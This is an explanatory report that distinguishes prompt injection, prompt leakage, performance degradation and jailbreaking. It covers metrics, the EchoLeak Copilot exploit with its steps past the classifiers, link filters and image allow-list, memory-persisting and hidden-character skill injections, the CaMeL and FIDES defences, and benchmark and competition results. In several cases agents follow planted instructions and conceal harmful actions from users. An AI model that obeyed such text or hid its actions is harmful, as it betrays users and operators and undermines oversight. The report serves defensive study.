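# Prompt injection, prompt leakage, performance degradation and harmful generation as separate failures of instruction-following language models

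## Four ways a prompt can make a model fail

An instruction-following language model is a computer program that carries out requests written in ordinary language. It learns first by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, then by training on examples and ratings of good answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies also build these models into their own products to answer customers, summarise documents or work as agents, which use tools to send mail, browse the web and run code.

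Instruction-following language models receive instructions as text, so anyone who controls part of the text can try to make them fail. An adversarial prompt is input written or computed for that purpose. It can cause at least four different failures, which hurt different people, though people tend to treat them as one problem called "prompt injection" or "jailbreaking". The model may obey someone with no authority over it (prompt injection), disclose its hidden instructions (prompt leakage), do its task badly (performance degradation), or produce content that its developer has prohibited because it could hurt someone (harmful generation).

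### How an application puts a prompt together

Several parties usually write the text that a model reads. The operator, the developer or company that builds an application on the model, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally never see. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives a typical example, in which the model is told that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. The application puts the system prompt first, then adds the conversation so far and the user's latest message.

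Many applications also add outside material to the prompt. In NIST's example, a user asks for a company's net income in one quarter, gets an answer, and then asks about operating cash flow. Before the model answers the second question, the application retrieves documents about the company's results and adds them to the prompt. With an agent, this happens repeatedly. The model's output triggers a tool, the tool's result is added to the prompt, and the model processes the whole prompt again before its next step.

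The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers add special markers to show where the system prompt stops and the user's turn starts, and they train models to give the system prompt more weight. This helps up to a point, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency from training that no other software enforces. The markers also show where text sits in the sequence, not who wrote it. If a user pastes a supplier's letter into a message, the letter sits inside the user's turn, and the model has to work out from the wording which sentences are the user's request.

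The model also can't ignore every imperative it finds in a document. "Please pay by Friday" is a fact to report if the user wants a summary of the letter, but it is close to an order if the user has told an agent to deal with the day's bills. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wants done, and a reader can't always tell either from the sentence alone.

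NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and a visitor who types a fragment of the command language gets the database to run it. Parameterised queries are a good remedy because they send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no clean equivalent, according to a summary by the testing-tool vendor Respan (2026) of current guidance from OWASP, a security nonprofit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that for the same reason prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

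An attacker therefore needs very little: some way of getting text into the context. NIST distinguishes query access, which any user of the application has, from resource control, the ability to change a document or web page that the model will later read. (Attackers who can corrupt the training data or alter the model itself have further options, but those don't go through a prompt.)

### One invoice, four failures

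Suppose a firm's accounts department uses an assistant whose system prompt reads "Summarise each invoice in three sentences. Flag any total above 5,000 euros." Suppliers can also question the assistant through the firm's web portal. A clerk uploads an invoice listing three items at 2,400, 1,850 and 950 euros, and asks for a summary. A correct answer gives the total, 5,200 euros, and flags it.

Suppose the supplier adds a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to reply only "APPROVED". The clerk can't see the line, but the text-extraction software picks it up. If the assistant replies only "APPROVED", that is prompt injection, and the firm has lost control of the task. The attacker in such cases is typically an outsider who never talks to the assistant, and the victim is the user or the user's employer. This is the indirect form of prompt injection because the instruction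 arrives in untrusted content, which is text whose author has no authority to instruct the model.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that override the operator's. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) gives the example of a website that asks visitors to describe themselves and then recommends a book. If a visitor types an instruction instead of a description, the model may follow it, at the operator's expense. The harm depends mostly on what the model can do. A clerk who sees APPROVED instead of a summary will probably just be puzzled, but an agent with access to the payment system could do much more damage.

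In prompt leakage, the supplier instead goes to the portal and asks a few innocent-sounding questions about how the assistant decides what to mention, and the assistant recites its instructions. It has mishandled no invoice, and the clerk notices nothing. The victim is the operator, whose instructions are no longer secret, and the attacker is usually a user or a competitor posing as one. Whether the leak matters depends on what the prompt contained. Here the supplier learns that the threshold is 5,000 euros and can bill the 5,200 as two invoices of 2,600. By Respan's account, OWASP draws the line in about the same place, treating exposure as a security matter when the leaked text reveals secrets, trust boundaries or policy logic that materially help an attacker. OWASP also holds that operators should never treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. That seems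 right for this firm, which already had a problem before the leak if its only protection against split invoices was that nobody knew the threshold.

Performance degradation makes the model's work less accurate. It can happen when the invoice has no hidden line and is otherwise honest, but includes a paragraph about last year's orders which mentions that the supplier credited 1,300 euros against an earlier bill. The assistant subtracts the credit, reports a total of 3,900 euros and raises no flag. The paragraph contains no instructions for the assistant to follow. It is a distractor, which is text that lowers the model's accuracy because it is irrelevant to the task or misleading about it. The user then relies on a wrong total. The total is wrong whether the supplier planted the paragraph or just writes untidy invoices, and it may be impossible to tell which.

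Quality also covers speed and availability. An input that makes the model do a huge, pointless computation delays other users and raises the operator's costs. OWASP calls this weakness unbounded consumption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as excessive, uncontrolled use of the model that lets attackers disrupt a service, run up its costs or copy the model.

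Finally, a user asks the assistant for a convincing fake invoice in the name of a real company, and presents this as material for a course on spotting fraud. Assume that the model would have refused the bare request. If the disguise works, the user has carried out a jailbreak, which means obtaining harmful generation from a model trained to refuse it. The person harmed is whoever pays the invoice, who has no part in the conversation and so can't object. In the white-type case, a good defence would have protected the clerk by doing what the clerk asked, whereas here the mistake is doing what the user asks.

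A single attack can involve more than one of these failures. The white line could instead ask for the system prompt, in which case the injection would cause leakage. The reply "APPROVED" is also a useless summary, so an accuracy test would score it as degraded performance. This overlap causes few problems as long as anyone who reports a number states which failure it measures.

### How to measure each failure

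For injection the usual figure is the attack success rate: successes divided by attempts. If the hidden line takes over the assistant on 4 of 50 invoices, the rate is 4/50, or 8%. A supplier who sends invoices every week cares more about the chance that at least one of several tries works. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the rate within *k* tries is

$$ASR_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

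If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.08 and an attacker makes *k* = 10 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The same assistant can therefore be reported as failing on 8% of attacks or against 57% of attackers.

That formula assumes the tries are independent. Suppose the hidden line always succeeds with one invoice layout, which makes up 8% of invoices, and never with any other. Then ten tries on the same invoice achieve no more than one, and the success rate within ten tries stays at 8%. An attacker who rewrites the line after every failure (an adaptive attack) may do better than the formula predicts. Measuring the rate over *k* tries is therefore much more reliable than extrapolating it from single tries.

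Leakage calls for a comparison between the text that came out and the true system prompt. One simple version is the share of the true prompt's words that reappear:

$$similarity = \frac{words\ of\ the\ true\ prompt\ found\ in\ the\ leak}{words\ in\ the\ true\ prompt}$$

The firm's prompt has 12 words. If the assistant divulges "Summarise the invoice in three sentences and flag totals above 5,000 euros", it reproduces 9 of the 12, for a similarity of 75%. But counting words can misjudge how much was disclosed. "Invoices over five thousand euros get flagged; summaries run to three sentences" reveals everything in the prompt but scores 3 out of 12, or 25%. A copy that is perfect except for a threshold of 500 instead of 5,000 scores 92% but lacks the one fact the supplier wanted. Detecting disclosure in substance requires a measure of meaning, or a person to compare the two texts.

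For degradation the question is how much of its normal accuracy the model loses:

$$relative\ drop = 1-\frac{accuracy\ under\ attack}{clean\ accuracy}$$

An assistant that gets 90% of totals right on clean invoices and 63% on invoices with stray figures has a relative drop of 1 − 0.63/0.90 = 30%. Dividing by clean accuracy makes strong and weak models comparable, but the result doesn't show how accurate they were on clean inputs. A model that falls from 50% to 35% has the same 30% drop and is wrong far more often, so it is best to see both accuracies. The formula doesn't measure slowness or cost, which need their own metrics, such as the ratio of computing time with and without the hostile input.

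The rate of harmful generation is the share of forbidden requests that get harmful answers. If 200 disguised requests get 6 harmful answers, the rate is 3%. A person or a classifier (a model that labels text) has to decide which answers are harmful, and graders may disagree about cases such as a fake invoice too clumsy to fool anyone. A model can also score 0% by refusing everything, so the rate means little without the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the model or its filters turn away.

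None of these percentages can substitute for another. An 8% injection rate and a 3% rate of harmful answers have different denominators and different victims, so the lower figure doesn't mean the assistant is safer against jailbreaks than against injection.

### The dispute over names

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user asked whether services built around GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, arrived at the phrase independently and popularized it that September, though Learn Prompting credits him with coining it. Willison has since insisted on separating injection, which exploits the model's failure to tell the developer's instructions from untrusted input, from jailbreaking, which gets past the model's own safeguards, with or without an application around it.

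When Sander Schulhoff, who runs Learn Prompting, wrote the paper on HackAPrompt, a large competition he organised in attacking models, he could find no settled definitions and took jailbreaking to be a subset of prompt injection. He has since said publicly that an exchange on X with Willison and others convinced him the two are distinct, though he adds that they can generally cause the same harms. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats them as distinct techniques, each of which can be used to aid the other.

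OWASP, by contrast, has moved to a broad definition of prompt injection. According to SC Media, its 2023 description was fairly narrow and closely tied to jailbreaks. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* applies the term whenever user prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. OWASP (2026) issued the current edition on August 3, 2026, and according to Respan it keeps the broad definition. The input may be a user's text, a retrieved page, a tool's output, an image or something in the model's stored memory. Jailbreaking is the subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols.

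This definition has a practical justification, because the people who secure an application have to deal with all hostile input at the same point, and much of it exploits the same missing boundary. But taken literally, the definition also covers the untidy invoice, whose stray figures changed the output in a way no developer intended. A term that broad gives developers little idea of what to fix.

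NIST takes a position in between, separating jailbreaks from prompt injection less cleanly than Willison does. It groups all attacks by the application's main user as direct prompting attacks. These include jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions follow higher-trust ones such as the system prompt. NIST also describes an attacker injecting a jailbreak to override the system prompt, so the same input can be both. It puts indirect injection in a separate class because that attack requires control of a resource.

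More useful for present purposes is NIST's sorting of attacks by what the attacker wants. Availability attacks disrupt other people's timely access to the system. Integrity attacks make it work against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's. Privacy attacks obtain restricted information, which includes training data and users' documents as well as system prompts. Misuse attacks get round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. NIST lists some techniques under several objectives, since the same trick can serve different ends. The four failures match these objectives fairly well, and OWASP's headings rather less well:

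| Failure | Closest objective in NIST | Closest entry in OWASP's 2026 list, as Respan gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Integrity | Prompt Injection |
| Prompt leakage | Privacy | Hidden Context Exposure |
| Performance degradation | Integrity for wrong answers, availability for slow or missing ones | Misinformation (which also covers errors that nobody provoked); Unbounded Consumption |
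| Harmful generation | Misuse | None of its own; jailbreaks fall under Prompt Injection |

The choice of names affects the statistics. Respan reports that OWASP's volunteers collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition and could classify 6,639 of them. Practitioners again voted prompt injection the top risk, yet on raw incident counts it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that teams work hard to stop injection and fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but databases may also record the loss (leaked files, say) rather than the method of attack, in which case some injections are counted under another heading. Names for individual attacks vary too. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by four targets that partly match the failures above, and they found one well-known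 method under 29 different names.

From here on, "prompt injection" means only that a model obeys instructions from someone with no authority to give them, either a stranger whose text the model reads or a user who oversteps the operator's limits. "Jailbreak" means that a user gets a model to generate harmful content it was trained to refuse, and "adversarial prompt" is the general term. When a source uses "prompt injection" for everything, this report classifies its results by the failure it measured.

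## An email that took over an office assistant, and defences built into the system

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, is a well-documented case of indirect prompt injection against a widely used office assistant. Researchers at Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal a firm's confidential information by emailing one employee. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

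### How the attack worked

Copilot answers employees' questions using passages it retrieves from the firm's own material. According to the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot could draw on the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Only employees can talk to Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email, which then sits in the mailbox that Copilot searches.

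Microsoft ran classifiers meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past them by wording the email as a message to its human recipient, with no mention of AI, assistants or Copilot. The email also had to turn up in Copilot's search results, so the researchers made it long and divided it into sections on subjects employees often ask about, to make many different questions match at least one section.

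Once the email was in the context, the model followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information it could find in the context and wrote a web address containing it. Web servers can record every address a browser requests, so if a browser requested this one, whoever ran the server could read the information. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed some less common ways of writing a link. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because browsers fetch images without a click.

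The remaining protection was in the browser, which allowed the Copilot page to load images only from listed sites. The attackers' server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it passed the secret on because it would fetch an outside address on request. Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee, but the email contained an instruction not to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

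So the employee saw Copilot answer an ordinary question, and nothing seemed wrong. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched, but no other files.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes Microsoft's advisory, which describes "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. Microsoft may have closed the routes by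 which data got out, or it may have made the model less likely to follow instructions in an email. If it only closed the routes, an attacker could still hijack the assistant for some other purpose.

No customer seems to have lost anything. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this, and The Hacker News found no evidence of malicious use. Aim Security sold protection against this type of attack, so it had an interest in making the attack sound important, but Microsoft's fix and the severity score suggest that the danger was real.

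### Why a filter for harmful language doesn't help

Unlike the user in a jailbreak, the EchoLeak user was innocent. They might have asked about parental leave and received an answer about parental leave with an image attached. The email contained no threats, abuse or dangerous chemistry, so a filter for harmful language had nothing to find. The damage came from what the assistant did with the firm's data. Ravia points out that the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to the recipient, which makes such an email hard to catch even for a classifier built to find injections.

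Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation caused the model to use internal data without the user's consent. This breaks the old computer security rule of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. An outsider's email should not be able to make the assistant use an employee's files, whatever its wording.

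Willison (2025) had already seen the same pattern in about a dozen products. He calls it the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and has some way to send data out. Taking away any one of these would have prevented the theft, but an office assistant that can't read email or the company's files would be of little use.

EchoLeak put at risk information that belonged to Microsoft's customers rather than to Microsoft, the operator, so it wasn't prompt leakage. The same attack could probably have extracted the system prompt too, since everything in the context was exposed. An operator can keep secrets out of a system prompt, but an assistant that answers questions about an employee's mail needs access to that mail. The protection therefore has to control what the assistant does with it.

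### Planning before reading

Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions, or train classifiers to detect them. They can also assume that a model will sometimes obey hostile text, and build the surrounding software so that this does little harm. Willison proposed one such design, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. It divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content, but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output under a name, which the privileged model can use to refer to the output without reading it.

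An attacker who controls the untrusted content then can't make the assistant take an extra action, but may still be able to change the details of an action the user requested. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this gap in 2025 and built CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and explains the new design.

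Their example is a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL's privileged model turns this request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. Simplified, it looks something like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
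name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes, replacing Bob's address with another and adding an instruction to forward every file in the folder.

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't read the notes, so the instruction to forward every file can't add a line to the program.

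2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes and attaches tags to them. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.

3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. The attacker's edit works on this model, and the address is the wrong one. But the model can only return values. It has no means of sending anything, and nothing it writes goes back to the privileged model as an instruction. The interpreter tags both values as derived from the notes.

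4. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with its permitted readers.

5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the operator's policy for that tool. A policy might require that the recipient's address comes from the user or a trusted contact list, or that the recipient already has permission to read the document. The attacker's address meets neither condition. The interpreter refuses to send the email, or asks the user to approve it.

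Under the Dual LLM pattern alone, the document would have gone to the attacker at the last step, because the user had asked for every action in the program. Sandboxing, which confines a program to a fixed set of permissions, wouldn't have helped either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an assistant may send email at all, an injected prompt can make it include the secret in a plausible email.

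The same trace also shows two drawbacks. Even if nobody has tampered with the notes, Bob's address still comes from them, so the user has to approve a harmless email unless Bob already has access to the document. And if an attacker changes the document's name instead of the address, Bob may receive the wrong file, because the policy allows the email as long as he has permission to read that file.

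### Labels on everything

Researchers at Microsoft developed a related system, FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. Information-flow control is a long-standing method in computer security. The software labels each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. FIDES uses one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality (the set of people who may read the data). When the agent combines two texts *x* and *y*, only people who may read both can read the result:

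$$readers(x,y) = readers(x)\cap readers(y)$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. For integrity, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

FIDES can then enforce two rules. An action with real consequences goes ahead only if the decision to take it, and the details the policy covers, rest on trusted data. And a message goes out only if everyone who will receive it may read what it contains:

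$$recipients \subseteq readers(message)$$

The confidentiality rule limits what a hijacked agent can disclose, but doesn't stop a hijack by itself. Both rules are ordinary software checks, so an attacker can't override them with injected instructions.

Once a simple agent with these labels reads one email from outside, its whole context counts as untrusted and it can no longer take any important action. Like CaMeL, FIDES therefore stores the untrusted parts of a tool's result in variables that the planning model doesn't read. But CaMeL plans the whole job in advance, while FIDES chooses one step at a time and can pass its planner a little information from the untrusted data.

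Costa and colleagues illustrate this with three requests. When asked to forward the three latest emails to a colleague, the planner passes them along without reading them. When asked to send a summary instead, it has a quarantined model write the summary and passes that along unread. The third request, to check whether any of the emails proposes a meeting and create a calendar entry if one does, is harder because the next action depends on what the emails contain. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show the planner only this answer. An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants, which go into the calendar without the planner reading them.

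CaMeL can also handle this kind of choice if the privileged model writes both options into the program beforehand. Neither design works well for a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", because the user has asked for the text to determine the actions.

### The price in unfinished tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack, and contains 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. In a test under attack, the agent works on a user task, and some of the data it reads contains instructions to carry out an attacker's goal. Automatic checks then determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Researchers also run the user tasks without an attack to measure how much a defence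 reduces the agent's ability to complete them.

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. AgentDojo's own checks counted 160, but the researchers reviewed the successes by hand and rejected eight. With FIDES and its policies switched on, none succeeded. This is how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

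| Agent | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both are protected. Compared with an unprotected agent, the average over the four environments falls from about 84% to 50%. Part of this large drop occurred because the model, GPT-4o, often mixed up its variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. With the policies turned off to isolate the effect of the extra complexity, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent.

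Other losses are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

The evidence for CaMeL is patchier. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at "comparable task performance". Later tests by Nikolaou and colleagues were less encouraging. They ran all 97 user tasks without attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and CaMeL completed 49 of them (51%). They didn't run the same model undefended, so it's unclear how many of the failures were due to CaMeL and how many to the model, though the breakdown gives some idea. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either CaMeL or their own extension of it, and better models would probably fix many of these. In another 17, both systems blocked the plan although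 there was no attacker, and a better model wouldn't necessarily remove these false refusals.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, used a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They selected 40 AgentDojo office tasks, and the model completed all of them under attack without any defence. None of the attacks worked. The researchers then had another model rewrite the 40 cases so that the injected instructions were conditional, stayed on the user's topic and altered only the content of an action or answer. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases against the undefended model (7 of 40) and 2.5% against CaMeL (1 of 40), but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. The undefended model's perfect score comes from the original cases, so the two completion rates aren't directly comparable, and 40 cases is a small sample. Still, the gap is large enough that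 "comparable task performance" looks doubtful as a general description.

The rewritten cases also show how outdated AgentDojo has become as a test of security. Its attacks are fixed texts, so a defence may do well by recognising their style. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced them with attacks that a language model revises after seeing which versions succeed. They found that fixed benchmarks often overestimate how well defences work, although some defences that restrict the agent's actions still gave real protection.

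Ma and colleagues also grouped the user's requests by how specific they were. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and let the content determine what to do. These requests are the most convenient for users, who delegate to avoid spelling everything out.

### Gaps in the checks

CaMeL and FIDES check what an agent does through its tools, but in EchoLeak the secret leaked through an image in Copilot's answer, without a tool call. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless in their main design and check policies just before tool calls. They note that the software can also check answers when this assumption doesn't hold, as it didn't for Copilot. To prevent another leak like EchoLeak, an operator has to treat displaying an answer as an action that can send data out.

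Chang and colleagues describe a similar case from July 2026, an attack on a command-line assistant on a Mac in which one cell of a spreadsheet contained the injected instruction. The user asked about a single customer, but the model's answer included a control sequence with data from other customers' rows. The model only wrote text, but the Mac's terminal program turned the control sequence into a network request that sent the data out.

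The checks also don't establish that an answer is true. If a hostile invoice gets the quarantined model to report a total of $50 instead of $500, the summary still goes to the right person with the correct labels, but the total is wrong. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make a summary empty. An operator can require trusted data for every detail of an action, but most useful tasks would then fail.

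Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison worries about this more than about the technology, and so did CaMeL's designers. If the system asks for approval too often, people start to approve everything, and the approval step stops protecting them. CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule that every security incident an agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed to a specialist team. Nikolaou and colleagues, who give this example, built an extension that examines the whole plan before anything runs.

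The guarantee can also break when protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) constructed an attack in which one CaMeL agent passed untrusted text to another, which received it as its user's request. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% once the agents also passed on where each value had come from. Even an average rate of 0.2% matters, because an attacker needs only one route that works. The loss in completed tasks was modest for the strongest models, but the agents ran without any security policies, so that result leaves out the tasks that policies would have blocked.

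### When the same sentence is an attack, and when it isn't

All of these designs depend on sorting text into trusted and untrusted, but whether a sentence counts as an instruction also depends on the user's request, as with "Please pay by Friday" in the supplier's letter. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asks for a summary, the sentence is part of the content, and an agent that sends the report has been hijacked. If the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate instruction, and an agent that ignores it has failed at its task.

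Chang and colleagues therefore classify each attack together with the user's task and the system it targets. They use nine dimensions, each with two possible values, and include a dimension only if it affects which defences work. One of their examples is a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-24299, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in May 2026:

| Dimension | What it records | The 2026 Copilot attack |
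|---|---|---|
| Source label | Whether the system treats the source as trusted | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | Whether the attack needs one text or several | One |
| Presentation visibility | Whether the user can see the injected text | Visible |
| Instruction interpretability | Whether a person could understand it without decoding | Understandable |
| Conditionality | Whether the attack waits for a stated condition | Conditional |
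| Agent state modification | Whether it aims at a lasting change, for example in memory | Lasting change |
| Topic relation | Whether it concerns the user's topic | Off-topic |
| Intended effect | Whether it changes the choice of actions or only their content | Content only |
| Original-task completion | Whether it leaves the user's task intact | Intact |

Rehberger's attack started with a seemingly ordinary document about Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot produced one and then asked whether the information had been helpful, as the injected text required. Any reply, positive or negative, made Copilot save a malicious instruction to its long-term memory. The instruction persisted across conversations and influenced later answers that contained the user's secrets.

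Deleting the document afterwards wouldn't have helped, because the instruction no longer depended on it. Information-flow control wouldn't necessarily have helped either. It can limit what the Einstein document causes while the document is in the context and labelled untrusted. But assistants store the user's preferences in memory and may treat whatever they find there as trusted guidance. If the software saves the text without the label, an outsider's instruction comes back in the next conversation looking like the user's own wish. Chang and colleagues conclude that a defence must also control what an agent may write to memory and how it reuses what is stored there. The most direct remedy is probably to keep the untrusted label on the memory entry permanently, just as Peters-Gill and colleagues track origins between agents. The operator would then have to decide what an assistant may do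 with preferences it learned from documents.

AgentDojo wouldn't have revealed this weakness, since its attacks don't try to change an agent's memory. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks, some of which cover memory. Together, the nine still left out 19 of the 144 possible pairings of attack properties. A low attack success rate on any one of them may therefore be irrelevant to an assistant with a memory.

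A trusted label can also be wrong from the start. In February 2026 Rehberger demonstrated an attack through a "skill", a package of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task. He took a legitimate skill about good security practice and added instructions in characters that don't appear on screen, so someone who read the skill before installing it would have seen only the original advice. Claude loaded the skill as a trusted resource, followed the hidden instructions and ran a command the attacker had chosen.

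These were all researchers' demonstrations, like EchoLeak. But Peters-Gill and colleagues cite earlier work that documented injected text on public web pages and in other online sources, where any web-browsing agent may come across it.

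## How often current agents are hijacked, and what training and detection change

CaMeL and FIDES assume that a model will sometimes obey hostile text. How often this happens varies enormously between models, and for the same model it varies with the agent's task.

### A competition to hijack agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government AI institutes helped design it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, most of them released in 2025, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

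The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. Each scenario specified the user's request, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

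An attack had to pass two checks, except in nine scenarios that used only one. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the answer revealed the attack. The organisers wanted attacks that a user wouldn't notice, like the EchoLeak email, which contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email.

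This second check lowers the published rates a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%, and hid the action in 23.7% of the cases where it took one. Dividing 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For irreversible actions such as a bank transfer, 2% is the more useful number, because the user has lost the money even if the agent mentions the transfer afterwards.

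Other features of the competition pushed the rates up. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have either piece of information. The organisers also asked providers to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. An attacker with several turns might succeed more often.

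All 13 models were vulnerable to some attacks. The attack success rates for Moonshot's Kimi K2 (4.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) were between those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a pilot round) and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes against each model rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts, so participants kept finding new attacks that worked until the end.

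Anthropic proposed the competition, some of its staff are among the paper's authors, and its models did best. Participants can't have favoured them deliberately, because the website hid the models' names. Most models also had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. The choice of scenarios could still have suited some models better than others. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

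General ability doesn't explain the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all models, the correlation between this score and the attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

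### Attacks that carry over to other models

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba (one that anyone can download and run), 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

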